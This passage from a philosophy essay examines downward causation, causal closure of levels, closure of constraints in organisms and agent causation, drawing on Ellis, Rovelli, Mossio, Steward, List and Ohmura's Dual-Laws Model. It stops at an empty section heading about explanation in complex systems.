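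A thermometer also includes one of those steps, because the air affects it in much the same way. Downward causation therefore doesn't require feedback. Feedback adds a reliable connection between the dial setting and the room's temperature despite disturbances. In the model, with enough heating available, someone who knows only that the set point is 37 can predict the body's temperature to within a degree while the surroundings vary between 7 and 17.

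## If the higher level is not closed, what is?

That prediction assumes the set point stays at 37°C. The set point rises in a fever, and the equation for body temperature doesn't determine when. An obvious remedy is to add whatever moves the set point, such as an infection, and ask whether the larger group of variables determines its own future.

Ellis takes this approach and concludes that in biology and engineering only a set of levels, taken together, is closed. Montévil and Mossio look for closure in how the constraints in a living thing maintain one another. Ellis cites their work in support of his view, but their kind of closure concerns what keeps a system in existence, which is a different question from what it will do next.

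### The landlord's daily visit

Ellis describes a level by its effective theory, a reliable rule that leads from the present values of the level's variables, v<sub>L</sub>, to later outcomes, o<sub>L</sub>:

ET<sub>L</sub>: v<sub>L</sub> → o<sub>L</sub>

The rule can be exact or statistical. Often it holds only under constraints that come from another level, which Ellis calls the level of influence, or LI. He then writes the law as

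ET<sub>L</sub>(C<sub>LI</sub>): v<sub>L</sub> → o<sub>L</sub>

where C<sub>LI</sub> stands for the constraints that conditions at the level of influence impose on level L. Some of these stay the same throughout, like the walls of a room. Others change, like the set point of a thermostat, and then v<sub>L</sub> alone no longer determines o<sub>L</sub>. At the very least, we have to take L and LI together.

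For example, suppose the tenant's room warms one degree a day while the dial is up and cools one degree a day while it is down. The landlord visits every evening, turns the dial up if the room has fallen to 17 degrees, turns it down if the room has reached 20, and otherwise leaves it alone.

| Day | Room temperature | Dial after the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | up |
| 2 | 18 | up |
| 3 | 19 | up |
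| 4 | 20 | down |
| 5 | 19 | down |
| 6 | 18 | down |
| 7 | 17 | up |

A room at 18 degrees is at 19 the next day if the dial is up, and at 17 if it is down. A dial that is up may or may not be up tomorrow, depending on the temperature. Neither variable fixes its own next value, but the two together fix both, so this is closure of a set of levels. (A record of past temperatures would also be enough, but only because a rise since yesterday reveals that the dial is up.)

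The pair is closed only while the landlord keeps to the routine. If a large gas bill leads the landlord to turn the dial down early, a closed set must also include the gas company.

### How far up does the set go?

For living things, Ellis lists nine levels: particle physics, nuclear physics, atomic physics, biomolecules, cells, organs, individuals, society and the natural environment. His list for machines has crystals, devices such as transistors, components and whole machines in the middle. In both lists, the things at one level are mostly parts of the things at the next level up.

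The physiologist Denis Noble proposed that no level in biology has a privileged causal role. Ellis extends this principle to physics, arguing that every level has its own effective theory, but he doesn't infer that every level is closed. Physicists have to design an experiment to establish a law about particles, and institutions have to pay for it, so people and society have already influenced what the particles in the experiment do.

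Ellis accepts that strict closure would require all nine levels, since every level interacts with every other. He therefore defines a looser condition, effective causal closure. A set of levels meets it when the set is large enough to function autonomously and we can treat all other influences as inputs that don't disrupt that autonomy. The condition holds only while nothing drastic happens outside the set. One of his examples of a drastic event is the COVID-19 pandemic, which grounded thousands of flights and so changed the motion of every atom in the aircraft.

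For a single cell, the effectively closed set consists of biomolecules and cells. For an organism, it runs from biomolecules up to the individual. Ellis considers the view that humans are essentially social and concludes that for us the set must also include society. He leaves out the three lowest levels because some states of matter, such as crystals, follow rules that hardly depend on the details of smaller scales.

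Ellis also defines a stronger relation. Two levels are inextricably intertwined if the effective dynamics of each cannot occur without the other. In his main example, the body consists of cells, and the cells need the blood that the heart and lungs supply. A computer is different, because its transistors would survive if someone took it apart. Intertwined levels need each other whatever happens elsewhere, whereas effective closure can break down in a pandemic.

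### The bank agreement and the cash machine

Suppose a customer has agreed with a bank to withdraw no more than £300 a day. When the customer asks for £250, the cash machine's program checks whether the request is within both the agreed limit and the balance. The result determines which transistors conduct and whether a motor pushes out notes. If the agreement had set the limit at £200, electrons would have flowed differently through the same circuits.

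Ellis uses a case like this to argue that the electrons in a computer are not closed by themselves. He thinks the computer isn't closed either, because people write the programs, choose the data and decide what the machines are for, so the closed set arguably extends all the way up to society. Ellis (2024) argues in *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* that knowing everything about the inside of a computer now will not tell you its state in a minute, because someone may press a key.

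This is a good example of downward causation by Woodward's standard. Lowering the limit to £200 blocks the request for £250 no matter how the bank's computer stores the number. It is less clear that the example shows what Ellis wants about closure. The agreement affects the cash machine only because someone has recorded it, and the record is itself an arrangement of electrons in a different building.

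### Chess on two planets

*Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (Ellis, 2020) includes an edited exchange in which the physicist Carlo Rovelli presses an objection of this kind. Rovelli grants that nobody can understand a brain or an economy without higher-level concepts. But he thinks the complete microphysical state at one time determines the probabilities of everything that happens later, and that a higher-level cause doesn't have to be added to that state because it is already part of it.

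Rovelli imagines chess players on two planets where everything looks the same, except that on one a player may castle after moving the king. The different rules will lead to different games, and so to different movements of matter. Rovelli says the microphysics of the two planets must already differ at the start, because players who have learned different rules have different memories and therefore different connections between their nerve cells.

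Ellis accepts that the microphysical state of a brain determines what happens over periods too short for the brain's structure to change. He objects that over longer periods the brain takes in new information and rewires itself, so its initial state can't determine what it will do. This is true if the state covers only the brain, but Rovelli had already said that it must include the surroundings.

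To be strictly certain of what the air in the tenant's room will do over the next ten minutes, someone would need to know the state of its surroundings out to 180 million kilometres, the distance light travels in that time. Ellis is right to insist that no room, brain or cash machine is closed at the level of particles. But a description can fail to be closed because it leaves out places as well as because it leaves out levels, and his computer examples leave out places. We can supply what is missing by mentioning the bank agreement or, in principle, by adding the particles that make up the bank. Only mentioning the agreement is practical, but it doesn't follow that only a set of levels could be closed.

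Ellis calls the appeal to the surroundings "the whole universe gambit" and gives several reasons why it fails. One is quantum chance. Nothing determines exactly when an excited atom emits a high-energy photon, and such a photon can damage a gene or a computer's memory. Rovelli claims only that physics fixes the probabilities. Ellis replies that specific events need explaining, such as the words in Rovelli's emails. But no fact about society determines when the atom emits its photon either. If quantum chance prevents the physical level from being closed, it also prevents Ellis's larger set from being closed.

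Another reason is that the weather is chaotic, so tiny differences now lead to large ones later, and the weather affects what people decide to do. Chaos limits what anyone can predict, but a system that nobody can predict may still have only one possible future. (Ellis adds that no physical quantity has an infinitely precise value. If so, the future may be open after all, but not because the description has left out a higher level.)

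Ellis also argues that the information reaching a brain cannot determine its microscopic state, because many different states could realise the same thought. This shows that the thought doesn't determine the microscopic state, but the particular light entering the eye and molecules already in the brain might still determine it.

Rovelli has the stronger argument about closure, but it undermines higher-level causes less than it might seem to. He agrees that smoking causes cancer. On his account, many of the physical states in which someone smokes develop into states in which that person has cancer, while otherwise similar states without smoking do not. This is close to Woodward's account of a cause. Unlike Kim, Rovelli does not combine the closure of physics with the exclusion principle.

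The levels in the chess example do differ in one way, since the rules can't change without a physical change, while many physical changes leave the rules the same. This is supervenience, and it gives the lower level a kind of priority, though not a causal one. We can still accept Noble's principle if we read it as advice to find out by experiment which levels have effects instead of deciding beforehand. Ellis's stronger claim, that all levels are equally valid causally because each has an effective theory, needs more support, because a rule can be reliable at one level and still have many more exceptions than the rules at another.

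### Electrons in a crystal

Ellis also uses crystals to argue that low-level physics is not closed. The laws that govern electrons and nuclei are the same at every point in space. But the atoms of a crystal sit in a repeating lattice, so the crystal looks the same only if we shift it by a whole number of lattice spacings. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. The lattice can vibrate, and its vibrations come in units called phonons, which behave like particles and deflect electrons.

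In Ellis's view, the lattice creates the phonons by downward causation. He argues that nobody could derive a metal's behaviour from the basic laws alone, because those laws have a symmetry that the metal lacks. He concludes that the levels of the electron and the crystal cannot be separated.

The physicists Thomas Luu and Ulf-G. Meißner had defended the opposite view in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019). They hold that the properties of a physical system follow in principle from its constituents, even when nobody can carry out the derivation. Their evidence comes from effective field theories, which describe a system with only the particles and forces that matter at a given energy, plus a series of ever smaller corrections. Ellis objected that such theories can't describe solids because they don't allow for symmetry breaking.

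Luu and Meißner (2020), in *Misconceptions on Effective Field Theories and spontaneous symmetry breaking*, call this his most serious error. A standard theory in their own field describes pions, light particles that exist because of a broken symmetry. The theorem that predicts pions also predicts phonons, and physicists have used it to build effective field theories of phonons.

They seem to be right about this, because symmetrical laws can have asymmetrical results. A pencil balanced on its tip falls in one direction, even though gravity doesn't pull it towards any particular side, because the pencil leans slightly or the air moves. A crystal's lack of symmetry therefore doesn't show that explaining it takes anything more than the laws and the exact state of its atoms and surroundings.

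Ellis could still point to materials whose behavior no one has managed to derive. He predicted that nuclear and particle physicists would never derive from the bottom up a successful theory of high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Luu and Meißner conceded in 2020 that no successful effective field theory of these materials existed, but denied that this was evidence for his view. They pointed out that physicists had once considered an important state of the carbon nucleus intractable, but calculated it from basic forces in 2011.

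They also say they can't judge whether their methods apply to evolution or elections. Their criticism therefore weakens the case for intertwined levels in solids, but doesn't directly affect the case for them in cells, bodies and societies.

### A loop of maintenance

A constraint stays nearly unchanged while it affects a process, but over longer periods it wears out. Montévil and Mossio say that it *depends* on another constraint if that other constraint channels the process that repairs or replaces it. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another member, each helps to maintain another member, and the set does not split into two separate closed sets.

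Here is a much simplified bacterium with three constraints:

- An enzyme speeds up the last step in making a lipid for the cell's membrane, which takes a small fraction of a second.
- The membrane keeps in the proteins and RNA that assemble into ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines. Assembling one takes about two minutes.
- A ribosome joins amino acids into a new copy of the enzyme. At 15 amino acids a second, an enzyme 300 amino acids long takes 20 seconds.

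The enzyme helps maintain the membrane, the membrane helps maintain the supply of ribosomes, and the ribosomes maintain the supply of the enzyme. None of the three is used up in the process. A real cell has many more constraints, including messenger RNA, which specifies the order of the amino acids and is not consumed when the ribosome reads it.

The enzyme and the ribosome each take longer to make than to do their work, but Montévil and Mossio point out that this can't be true of every constraint in such a loop. If it were, the times would get longer at each step and yet return to where they started. So unless all the times are equal, at least one constraint must depend on a process faster than its own. In the bacterium, that constraint is the membrane, which lasts for minutes only because enzymes keep supplying lipids in fractions of a second.

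A loop of constraints is closed only in the sense that its constraints maintain one another, and it still interacts with its surroundings. The bacterium takes in sugar, gives off heat and waste, and dies if the water around it boils. Montévil and Mossio stress that matter and energy must constantly flow through a living system, and that some of the constraints acting on it come from outside.

Not every cycle in nature qualifies either. Sea water evaporates, forms clouds, falls as rain and returns to the sea in rivers, but each stage turns into the next rather than staying unchanged while it channels another process. A Bénard cell in heated liquid comes closer because it helps to maintain itself by drawing in surrounding liquid. But it is a single constraint, whereas in the bacterium no constraint could last without the others.

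### A distinct kind of causation?

Mossio and colleagues claim that closure of constraints is a distinct causal regime. They first distinguish reactants, which a reaction uses up, from constraints, which survive it. Without enzymes and membranes, a bacterium's reactions could in principle still happen together, but they would be extremely unlikely to do so within the life of a cell. Constraints are therefore a kind of cause separate from the flow of matter and energy.

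This doesn't commit Mossio and colleagues to a whole that acts on its own parts. The parts of a closed organisation are the constraints, and each of them acts on processes that are not parts of the organisation in this sense, even when they take place inside the cell. The molecules of a wheel would still exist if someone took the wheel apart, but an enzyme could not last indefinitely outside the network that replaces it. They suggest that saying the enzyme "depends on the whole" can simply mean that it depends on this network of interactions. They find no clear case in biology that requires more, but leave open the possibility that there is one.

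Rovelli could accept nearly all of this, since the complete microphysical state of a bacterium includes its enzymes and its membrane. The regime is distinct from the flow of reactants, and its properties are distinct from those of the constituents taken separately, but it isn't distinct from everything physical. This claim of distinctness is therefore modest, and more secure than Ellis's claim that low-level physics is incomplete.

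Ellis reads these biologists and philosophers as having identified sets of levels that are effectively closed. He quotes Mossio's *Closure, causal* (2013), which defines closure as a feature of systems whose processes depend on each other for their production and maintenance, and together help to determine the conditions under which the organisation can exist. That definition doesn't require anything to determine the system's next state. The same loop of constraints can be at work in a bacterium about to meet glucose and in one about to meet an antibiotic, though their futures are very different. Montévil and Mossio also say that levels of description have no special role in what counts as a constraint. So closure of constraints is not a kind of closure of a set of levels, and it is even less like the informational closure of a program or a gas.

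### Does society belong in the set?

Both accounts need a way to keep the closed set from including everything. Montévil and Mossio require *direct* dependence, which keeps an organism separate from those it cooperates with. They suggest that a group of people in which some hunt and others cook isn't one closed system, even though everyone's survival depends on both, because the members depend on hunting only indirectly, with cooking and other steps in between.

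The requirement gives a sensible answer here, but its proponents admit that they have no theoretical justification for it beyond the thought that anything as complex as an organism needs close control over its parts. Some partnerships between species may also meet the requirement. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) allow that symbioses or ecosystems could realise closure, but they think closure is highly unlikely outside biology.

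Critics have complained that the theory is too liberal because it includes things that aren't alive. Rider answers in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* that they mistake it for a definition of life, and that it is better understood as a way of building models that deliberately leave out detail. This is a fair defence of the theory's usefulness, but it means that the exact boundary of a closed system depends partly on the model's purpose.

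Ellis has a harder problem, because effective closure allows us to treat some influences as inputs but he gives no exact test for which ones. If a cell can count as closed while it takes in food, it's not obvious why the air in the tenant's room can't count as closed while it takes in heat from a heater the landlord controls. He would say that a cell functions autonomously and the air does not, but then whether a system counts as closed depends mostly on what autonomy means.

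His treatment of human beings has the same difficulty. He adds society to the set because its influence on people is too deep to count as a mere input. But he leaves out the natural environment, even though a person can survive for years without society and only a few minutes without air.

As the set grows, it may also stop explaining anything. "The closed set runs from electrons to society" is as true of a cash machine that pays out as of one that refuses. The agreed limit of £200 explains why the machine refused to pay out £250. Ellis's modified law is useful because it leads us to look for a constraint that came from another level. Once we have found the constraint, adding the rest of that level explains little more, and we can use the constraint in an explanation without knowing whether any set of levels is closed.

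### Cells in a dish

Ellis argues that cells and bodies are inextricably intertwined. As evidence, he says that cells die within minutes if the heart stops supplying them with oxygen. This is roughly true of nerve cells in the brain, but skin cells last much longer, and biologists can grow new cells from skin taken a day or more after death.

Biologists have been growing animal cells outside the body for more than a century. The best-known human ones, HeLa cells, came from Henrietta Lacks's tumour in 1951, and their descendants are still dividing in laboratories around the world. HeLa cells are cancerous and far from typical, but ordinary human connective-tissue cells will also divide in a dish, about 50 times, if someone keeps them warm and supplies them with nutrients.

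Cells kept alive in a laboratory no longer depend on the body they came from. Ellis could reply that they still depend on higher levels, because the person who feeds them belongs to the level of individuals and the laboratory to the level of society. But the cells need oxygen, food, warmth and the removal of waste, and a body is only one way of providing these. A bacterium in a pond gets them without being part of any larger organism. Our cells ordinarily depend on our bodies, but "whatever happens elsewhere" is too strong.

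Liver cells cultured in a simple dish lose many of their specialised functions within days, even while they stay alive. The body therefore affects what a liver cell does as well as whether it exists, and a cell can need the body for one but not the other.

A transistor in a cash machine doesn't need the bank agreement to exist, but the agreement affects whether the transistor conducts. An enzyme in a red blood cell, by contrast, exists because a ribosome built it, but it then works for months in a cell that has no ribosomes.

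Ellis's modified law shows that behaviour at one level can depend on a constraint set at another, but not that only a set of levels could be closed. Under closure of constraints, constraints depend on each other for their existence, since each lasts only because others help to renew it. Ellis's notion of intertwined levels conflates dependence for behaviour with dependence for existence. He defines it by the *dynamics* of each level, but his argument about cells is mainly that they would not survive without the other levels.

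Neither kind of dependence prevents something from being a cause. The enzyme speeds up its reaction even though a ribosome had to build it, and the bank's limit affects the transistors even though the bank may change it tomorrow.

Given enough time, a thing's behaviour comes to depend on whatever its existence depends on. The antibiotic chloramphenicol stops a bacterium's ribosomes from making proteins. Over the next second, the enzymes already in the cell work just as they would if the ribosomes were still running. But enzymes wear out, and the cell cannot replace them while the drug is blocking its ribosomes, so the reactions they control eventually slow down.

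## Does an agent have causal powers of its own if they depend on other levels?

Enzymes depend on ribosomes, and people depend even more on other levels. Suppose the landlord reads about the price of gas and turns the tenant's dial down to 17 degrees. That action depended on working neurons, a gas market, a lease and perhaps parents who praised thrift. The tenant will still blame the landlord, not the neurons or the parents. Blaming the landlord may be a convenient shorthand, or the landlord may have a causal power of their own to change the room.

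### The landlord or the landlord's wishes?

We can say that a wish to save money and a belief about what the dial does made the landlord's arm move. Philosophers call this event causation. Believers in agent causation think that the landlord made the arm move, and that saying so is not just another way of mentioning the wish and the belief. The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) define it as the claim that a whole organism can have causal power that doesn't reduce entirely to the powers of its parts or to the state of its surroundings.

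Helen Steward (2017) explains in *Action as Downward Causation* why wishes and beliefs might not be enough to make a person the cause of an action. Desires are properties of the person, she writes, so a desire's causing something need not be the same as the person's causing it. If actions are only movements that desires and beliefs produce, the person seems to be just the place where this happens. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

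The argument seems to prove too much. When a stone breaks a window, the cause is the stone's hitting the glass at a certain speed, not the stone itself, yet nobody worries that the stone has disappeared. Steward's complaint is more convincing when a desire feels alien, as when an addict reaches for a drug while wishing not to want it. But then we need to say which desires count as the addict's own, and adding the addict as a further cause doesn't help with that.

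Agent causation also fits badly with Woodward's account, in which causes are variables. An experimenter can change what the landlord wants, but "the landlord" is not a variable with different values. The philosopher Randolph Clarke, whom Ohmura and colleagues follow, narrows the gap by holding that agent causation and event causation are the same relation and differ only in what does the causing.

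### What a cat settles

Steward wants to give the whole animal a causal role without appealing to an immaterial self. To raise an arm, a person needs certain neurons in the motor cortex to fire. If the person has to make them fire, that must take some earlier brain activity, which the person would also have to bring about, and so on. The regress ends only if an immaterial self sets off the neurons, which Steward rejects, or if the person's activity consists in the activity of neurons and other parts. Steward accepts the second option, but holds that the whole animal contributes by controlling its parts while they are working, not through an earlier event.

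Animals exercise this control by "settling" things. In Steward's example, a cat finds one bowl of wet food and one of dry. Hunger may guarantee that the cat will eat, but the cat settles which bowl to start with and how fast to chew. A lump of potassium skating across water settles nothing, because its properties and circumstances determine its path. An agent can't settle what is already settled, and in a deterministic world everything is settled in advance, so Steward concludes that such a world can contain no agents. *No Easy Compatibilism* describes the contrary view of Ned Markosian, who also believes in agent causation but thinks that treating agents as fundamental causes helps to reconcile free will with determinism.

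Steward also defends Sperry's rolling wheel against Kim, who asked why the molecules can't account for all the causation. Steward answers that molecules don't arrange themselves into wheels. A wheelwright has to bring tools, skill and materials together in the right order, and forces acting blindly on atoms seem a poor explanation of that coincidence. This helps to explain why there is a wheel, but it concerns what the wheelwright causes, so someone could accept it and still deny that the finished wheel moves its own atoms.

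### Is the whole bacterium the cause?

Potter and Mitchell distinguish two ways of explaining an agent away. Vertical reductionism replaces a description of the whole animal with a finer description of the same animal, down to its atoms if necessary. Horizontal reductionism attributes the animal's behavior to one part of it, such as a desire or a brain circuit.

They answer horizontal reductionism by arguing that living things are too integrated for it to work. When a bacterium swims towards food, receptors in its membrane send a signal along a chain of proteins to the flagella that propel it. But this pathway alone does not determine how the bacterium swims. The same food can have a different effect if the cell's metabolic state is different, and the cell also responds to temperature, acidity and how the concentration of food has been changing. The pathway looks self-contained only when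 experimenters hold the rest of the cell constant.

This is good evidence that the pathway isn't sufficient by itself, but it doesn't show that the whole bacterium is the cause, since the pathway and the metabolic state might be sufficient together. The parts of a storm also affect one another, and nobody thinks this makes the storm an agent. Ohmura and colleagues similarly object that integration gives a system no causal efficacy beyond that of its interacting parts.

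Potter and Mitchell could agree about the storm, because integration is only one of their eight conditions for agency, all of which are matters of degree. An agent must also persist, keep itself physically distinct from its surroundings, and be active from within instead of merely reacting. They point out that a mental task typically adds only 1 or 2% to the background activity of the brain regions involved. An agent must also have goals that come from its history. For example, a bacterium swims towards certain chemicals because its ancestors survived more often when they did so.

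### "My brain made me do it"

Sceptics argue that neurons alone cause our actions. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, sum up this argument with the slogan "My brain made me do it, therefore I couldn't have been free". Some sceptics cite experiments from the 1980s in which the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it. Brain activity began to build up about half a second before the movement, but people reported an urge to move only about a fifth of a second before it.

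Libet's results are a problem for the view that a conscious feeling has to start the process leading to an action. They don't show that decisions have no effects, because the brain activity that comes before the feeling could be the beginning of the decision.

Potter and Mitchell's main reply to the sceptic is the one List and Menzies gave about the reaching monkeys, whose actions depended on the overall pattern of spikes and not on the exact sequence. Potter and Mitchell add that the brain itself is insensitive to many differences between sequences. A neuron usually fires when enough signals reach it within a short time, and exactly when each one arrives often makes no difference. So the next neuron responds to the overall pattern, which is therefore more than a convenient summary for scientists.

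They also think that agency requires some chance at the lowest level, so that the details there leave something for higher levels to determine. But their argument about spikes depends on what would have happened if the spikes had been different. That would be the same in a deterministic brain, so the argument doesn't require chance.

### A decision that physics has already fixed

Christian List thinks that people can really do otherwise even if physics is deterministic. According to The Brains Blog's *1. The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, sceptics assume that free will requires goal-directed agency, alternative possibilities, causation of actions by mental states, or all three, and then claim that science has found no such thing. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List replies that free will is real but exists only at a higher level than physics.

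Suppose the landlord is standing at the dial, worried about money and still undecided. Many physical states could realise this situation. In one of them, p, the laws of physics determine that the landlord will turn the dial down. In another, q, they determine that the landlord will leave it alone. But in a theory of human agency, p and q are the same state, and either action can follow it. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, whom List cites in Scientific American's *Free Will Is Real*, says that the dynamics at the two levels need not "mesh".

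If List is right, an agent's level cannot be closed. The complete physical state predicts what the landlord will do but the agential state doesn't, so the level fails the closure test of Rosas and colleagues. It fails because it depends on lower-level detail, and that kind of failure can cast doubt on whether a variable is a cause. List can avoid this problem because the undecided state is different from the decision. Being undecided has no regular effect on the dial, but once the landlord has decided on 17, the dial goes to 17 however the brain realises the decision. Similarly, a nerve cell's voltage has a regular effect on the channels but not on its own future.

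It is less clear that the openness belongs to the landlord. If p and q differ only in the position of a few ions, those ions, rather than the landlord, seem to have settled the matter. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* describes an "atomic slit case" meant to show that physical facts can bear on what an agent can do. List has said that arguments from physical determinism to a lack of options confuse two levels. Birch (2020) replies in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument* with a version of such an argument that runs across the levels.

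List's agential state can also include the landlord's surroundings. *Once more* (2019), a hostile post by the biologist Jerry Coyne on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes List's definition of the state, which covers both the agent and the agent's large-scale environment. So the level at which List finds free will includes more than the agent.

### Two networks and a list

The Dual-Laws Model is an attempt to say in equations what an agent's own contribution could be. Its higher level consists of neural networks, which it treats as functions that turn inputs into outputs. Real networks handle long lists of numbers, but a made-up example with single numbers is enough to show how the model works. Let network X double a number and add 1, and let network Y triple it and add b, where b depends on the strengths of the connections inside Y:

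X(s) = 2s + 1

Y(s) = 3s + b

An index sequence is a list of labels that specifies which networks to apply and in what order. A pair of sequences, "X after Y" and "Y after X", specifies the equation X(Y(s)) = Y(X(s)). Suppose b is 5 and the input is 1. Y turns 1 into 8, and X turns 8 into 17. In the other order, X turns 1 into 3, and Y turns 3 into 14. The error is the difference between the two results, which is 3.

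Feedback then adjusts the connections in Y. If each step removes half the error, b falls from 5 to 3.5, then to 2.75, and approaches 2. When b is 2, both orders give 11, so the error is zero and the adjustment stops.

Now suppose the sequences change to specify X(X(s)) = Y(s) instead. At that moment b is still 2. Applying X twice turns 1 into 7, but Y turns 1 into 5, so the error is 2. Feedback starts again and raises b towards 4.

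Ohmura and colleagues call the change of sequence the cause and the later change in the connections the effect. The function Y supervenes on the connections in Y, since Y can't change unless they do. But the sequence does not supervene on the connections it controls, because it changed from one equation to another while b stayed at 2. They therefore think someone could intervene on the sequence without directly disturbing those connections. They deny that this is possible for a quantity such as an average firing rate, which can't change unless some spikes change.

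(They also say that a model with only one function would not work, because its error would always be zero. That isn't true of every equation. X(X(s)) = X(s) is false here, since X turns 1 into 3 and 3 into 7.)

Ohmura and colleagues interpret the equations as beliefs and desires, and the rule that changes the sequence as playing the role of "I". They call it agent causation when that rule replaces one desire with another, and causation by a mental event when feedback adjusts the neurons until the new desire is satisfied. The model therefore allows both kinds of causation, and they intend it to describe the most demanding kind of agent. They rank agents by whether the agent pursues a goal, switches between goals, generates goals, or determines its own acts.

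### Where does the brain keep the sequence?

If a brain uses an index sequence, some part of the brain has to store it. A later version of Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's model, in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, adds a neural circuit, A, that changes the sequence. They acknowledge that the sequence has its own physical state, and that the whole model is then a single system in which physical states determine later ones. The sequence is therefore independent of the networks it controls, but not of the total physical state of the brain, so the model doesn't answer Kim's restated argument.

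In the earlier *Formulation of downward causation in the brain*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2024) assumed that physics is not closed at the smallest scale, and described the whole as exerting a "configurational force" on its parts. They also required a higher level to consist of the same neurons as the lower level, with no additional material. When the controller is a different piece of matter, like a program in a computer's memory, they said, its influence is no mystery and does not count as downward causation. But in *Causal Stance*, they accept that the higher level includes additional physical entities, which select and order the functions. By their earlier standard, the step from the sequence to the networks is not downward causation, and resembles the step from the landlord's dial to the heater.

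The model contains a better candidate if feedback can also adjust the number that X adds, so that X(s) = 2s + a. The error in X(Y(s)) = Y(X(s)) is then b − 2a, which depends on both networks jointly, and many combinations of a and b give the same error. If each step lowers b by a tenth of the error and raises a by a fifth of it, the error halves each time. An error of 3 therefore lowers b by 0.3 and raises a by 0.6, whichever values of a and b produced it. The error is a higher-level variable with a regular effect on each of two lower-level ones, although in a realistic network the effect on one connection would also depend on the state of the others. But this influence works like that of the air temperature at a thermostat's sensor, and it doesn't need anything to play the role of "I".

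The level of the sequence isn't closed either. In *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) suppose that perceptual experience forms some of the equations and that language, which people learn from others, shapes the rest. They also suggest that once feedback has produced a conscious experience, it can influence which equation comes next. If so, the networks and the sequence affect each other. The rule for changing the sequence is independent only in the sense that the networks alone don't determine it.

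This weakens the claim that the model explains how an act begins, though the sequence can still be a cause. The landlord reaches for the dial because the sequence changed, but something made it change just then, and Steward's regress can start again with that cause. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi list the mechanism that selects the equations as an unsolved problem.

The formal conditions are also easy to meet. A short computer program could hold the two functions from the example and use a timer to switch between the two equations every minute. The timer would change the sequence from inside the system, independently of a and b, and feedback would meet the remaining conditions. Few people would call the timer an "I". Ohmura and colleagues admit that they can't yet explain how a system comes to have *meaningful* goals, and the program probably lacks such goals.

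The model is a formal proposal, and the papers that develop it report no experiments testing it. In 2024 its inventors wrote that there was no evidence for or against it. They now suggest building it in simulations or robots, because nobody knows whether real brains have index sequences or how to intervene on them.

### Where the goal comes from

None of these accounts gives an agent a causally closed level, and List's rules one out. If a power can be an agent's own without closure, "own" has to mean something other than independence from other levels. One possibility is that the agent is the source of the goal.

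By this criterion, the thermostat's power is not its own, because the landlord chose 17 degrees. A bacterium has a stronger claim to its own powers, since nobody chose its goals. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* traces this contrast to Immanuel Kant, who thought that a living thing is "both cause and effect of itself". A machine's parts are made according to an idea in the maker's mind, whereas the parts of an organism produce one another. A bacterium helps to keep itself in existence when it swims to food, while a thermostat does nothing for itself by keeping a room at 17 degrees.

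People are harder to classify, because they get many of their goals from parents and neighbours, and nobody chose their first goals. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* discusses a difficulty for the idea that a goal fails to be someone's own only if another agent planted it. Sally is a kind woman until a manipulator changes her character. Natalie undergoes the same change overnight because of an electromagnetic storm, then plans to kill her neighbour and does so. Nobody planted Natalie's goal, but many people hesitate to hold her fully responsible, just as they do with Sally. Some philosophers accept that Natalie is fully responsible. Either way, her plan caused the death, and the dispute is only about whether the plan was hers.

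A more useful question may be whether a goal can change in response to the agent's other goals and beliefs. The landlord learned thrift from other people, but may turn the dial back up after reading that cold rooms grow mould. Natalie's new goal didn't arise from anything she already cared about. A thermostat has no other goals that could lead it to revise its set point. A bacterium can change how it pursues food, but its basic goals change mostly through selection over generations. Agents meet this criterion to different degrees, and a person meets it far better than a bacterium does. The criterion also fits badly with closure, since a landlord who couldn't learn about mould would have less control over the goal.

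### Control over several outcomes

Alternatively, an agent's power may be its own to the extent that changes inside the agent, such as a different goal, would lead to different outcomes in the same surroundings. This is a weaker version of what Steward and List want, because it doesn't require more than one future to be open.

A simple thermostat switches a heater on or off, and its set point and sensor reading determine which. A bacterium such as *E. coli* alternates between swimming fairly straight and tumbling, which points it in a new, largely random direction. It tumbles less often when food is becoming more concentrated, and its internal state affects how it responds. The bacterium therefore has some control over when it tumbles but very little over where it points afterwards. Chance gives it many possible directions without giving it control over them, which is a problem for the view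 that chance adds to an agent's power.

A person can do far more than a thermostat in the same surroundings. A landlord could turn the dial up or down, photograph it or unscrew it from the wall. Having many possible outcomes isn't enough to make something an agent, though. A vending machine with 40 kinds of snack has more outputs than a thermostat but is no more of an agent, because the customer decides which snack comes out.

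### Surviving changes below

In a third sense, an agent's power could be its own if it is robust, meaning that the agent would have the same effect even if its parts changed. This is close to what Woodward requires of any higher-level cause, but an agent can also produce the same effect by different means.

Thermostats are robust only in a limited way. Different arrangements of electrons in the wires have the same effect on the heater, but if one wire comes loose, the thermostat has no other way of warming the room. Experimenters have greatly changed the amount of one protein in the pathway from food to flagella in *E. coli*, and the cells still returned accurately to their usual rate of tumbling after the surrounding concentration changed. A landlord who wants the room at 17 degrees can use the other hand if one is injured, or phone the tenant if the car breaks down. People lose neurons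 throughout their lives without losing most of their aims, but an anaesthetic that acts on enough neurons at once stops a person from pursuing any aim.

Of the three criteria, robustness bears most directly on whether the landlord's decision is a cause at all. If the result depended on exactly which neurons realised the decision to choose 17, a sceptic could fairly say that those neurons, rather than the decision, had caused the change. But robustness alone can't make a power an agent's own, because the pressure of a gas is at least as robust as the landlord's decision, and a gas has no goals to revise.

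## Which levels does an explanation of a complex system need?

Even if higher-level variables can be causes, an investigator still has to decide which variables to include in an explanation. A landlord's decision to turn down the heating has much the same effect whichever neurons realise it, so a tenant can explain a cold room without any neuroscience. But a psychiatrist explaining why a man became depressed may have to consider several levels, including his genes, his self-esteem and his marriage.

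### Water and air in the same pipe

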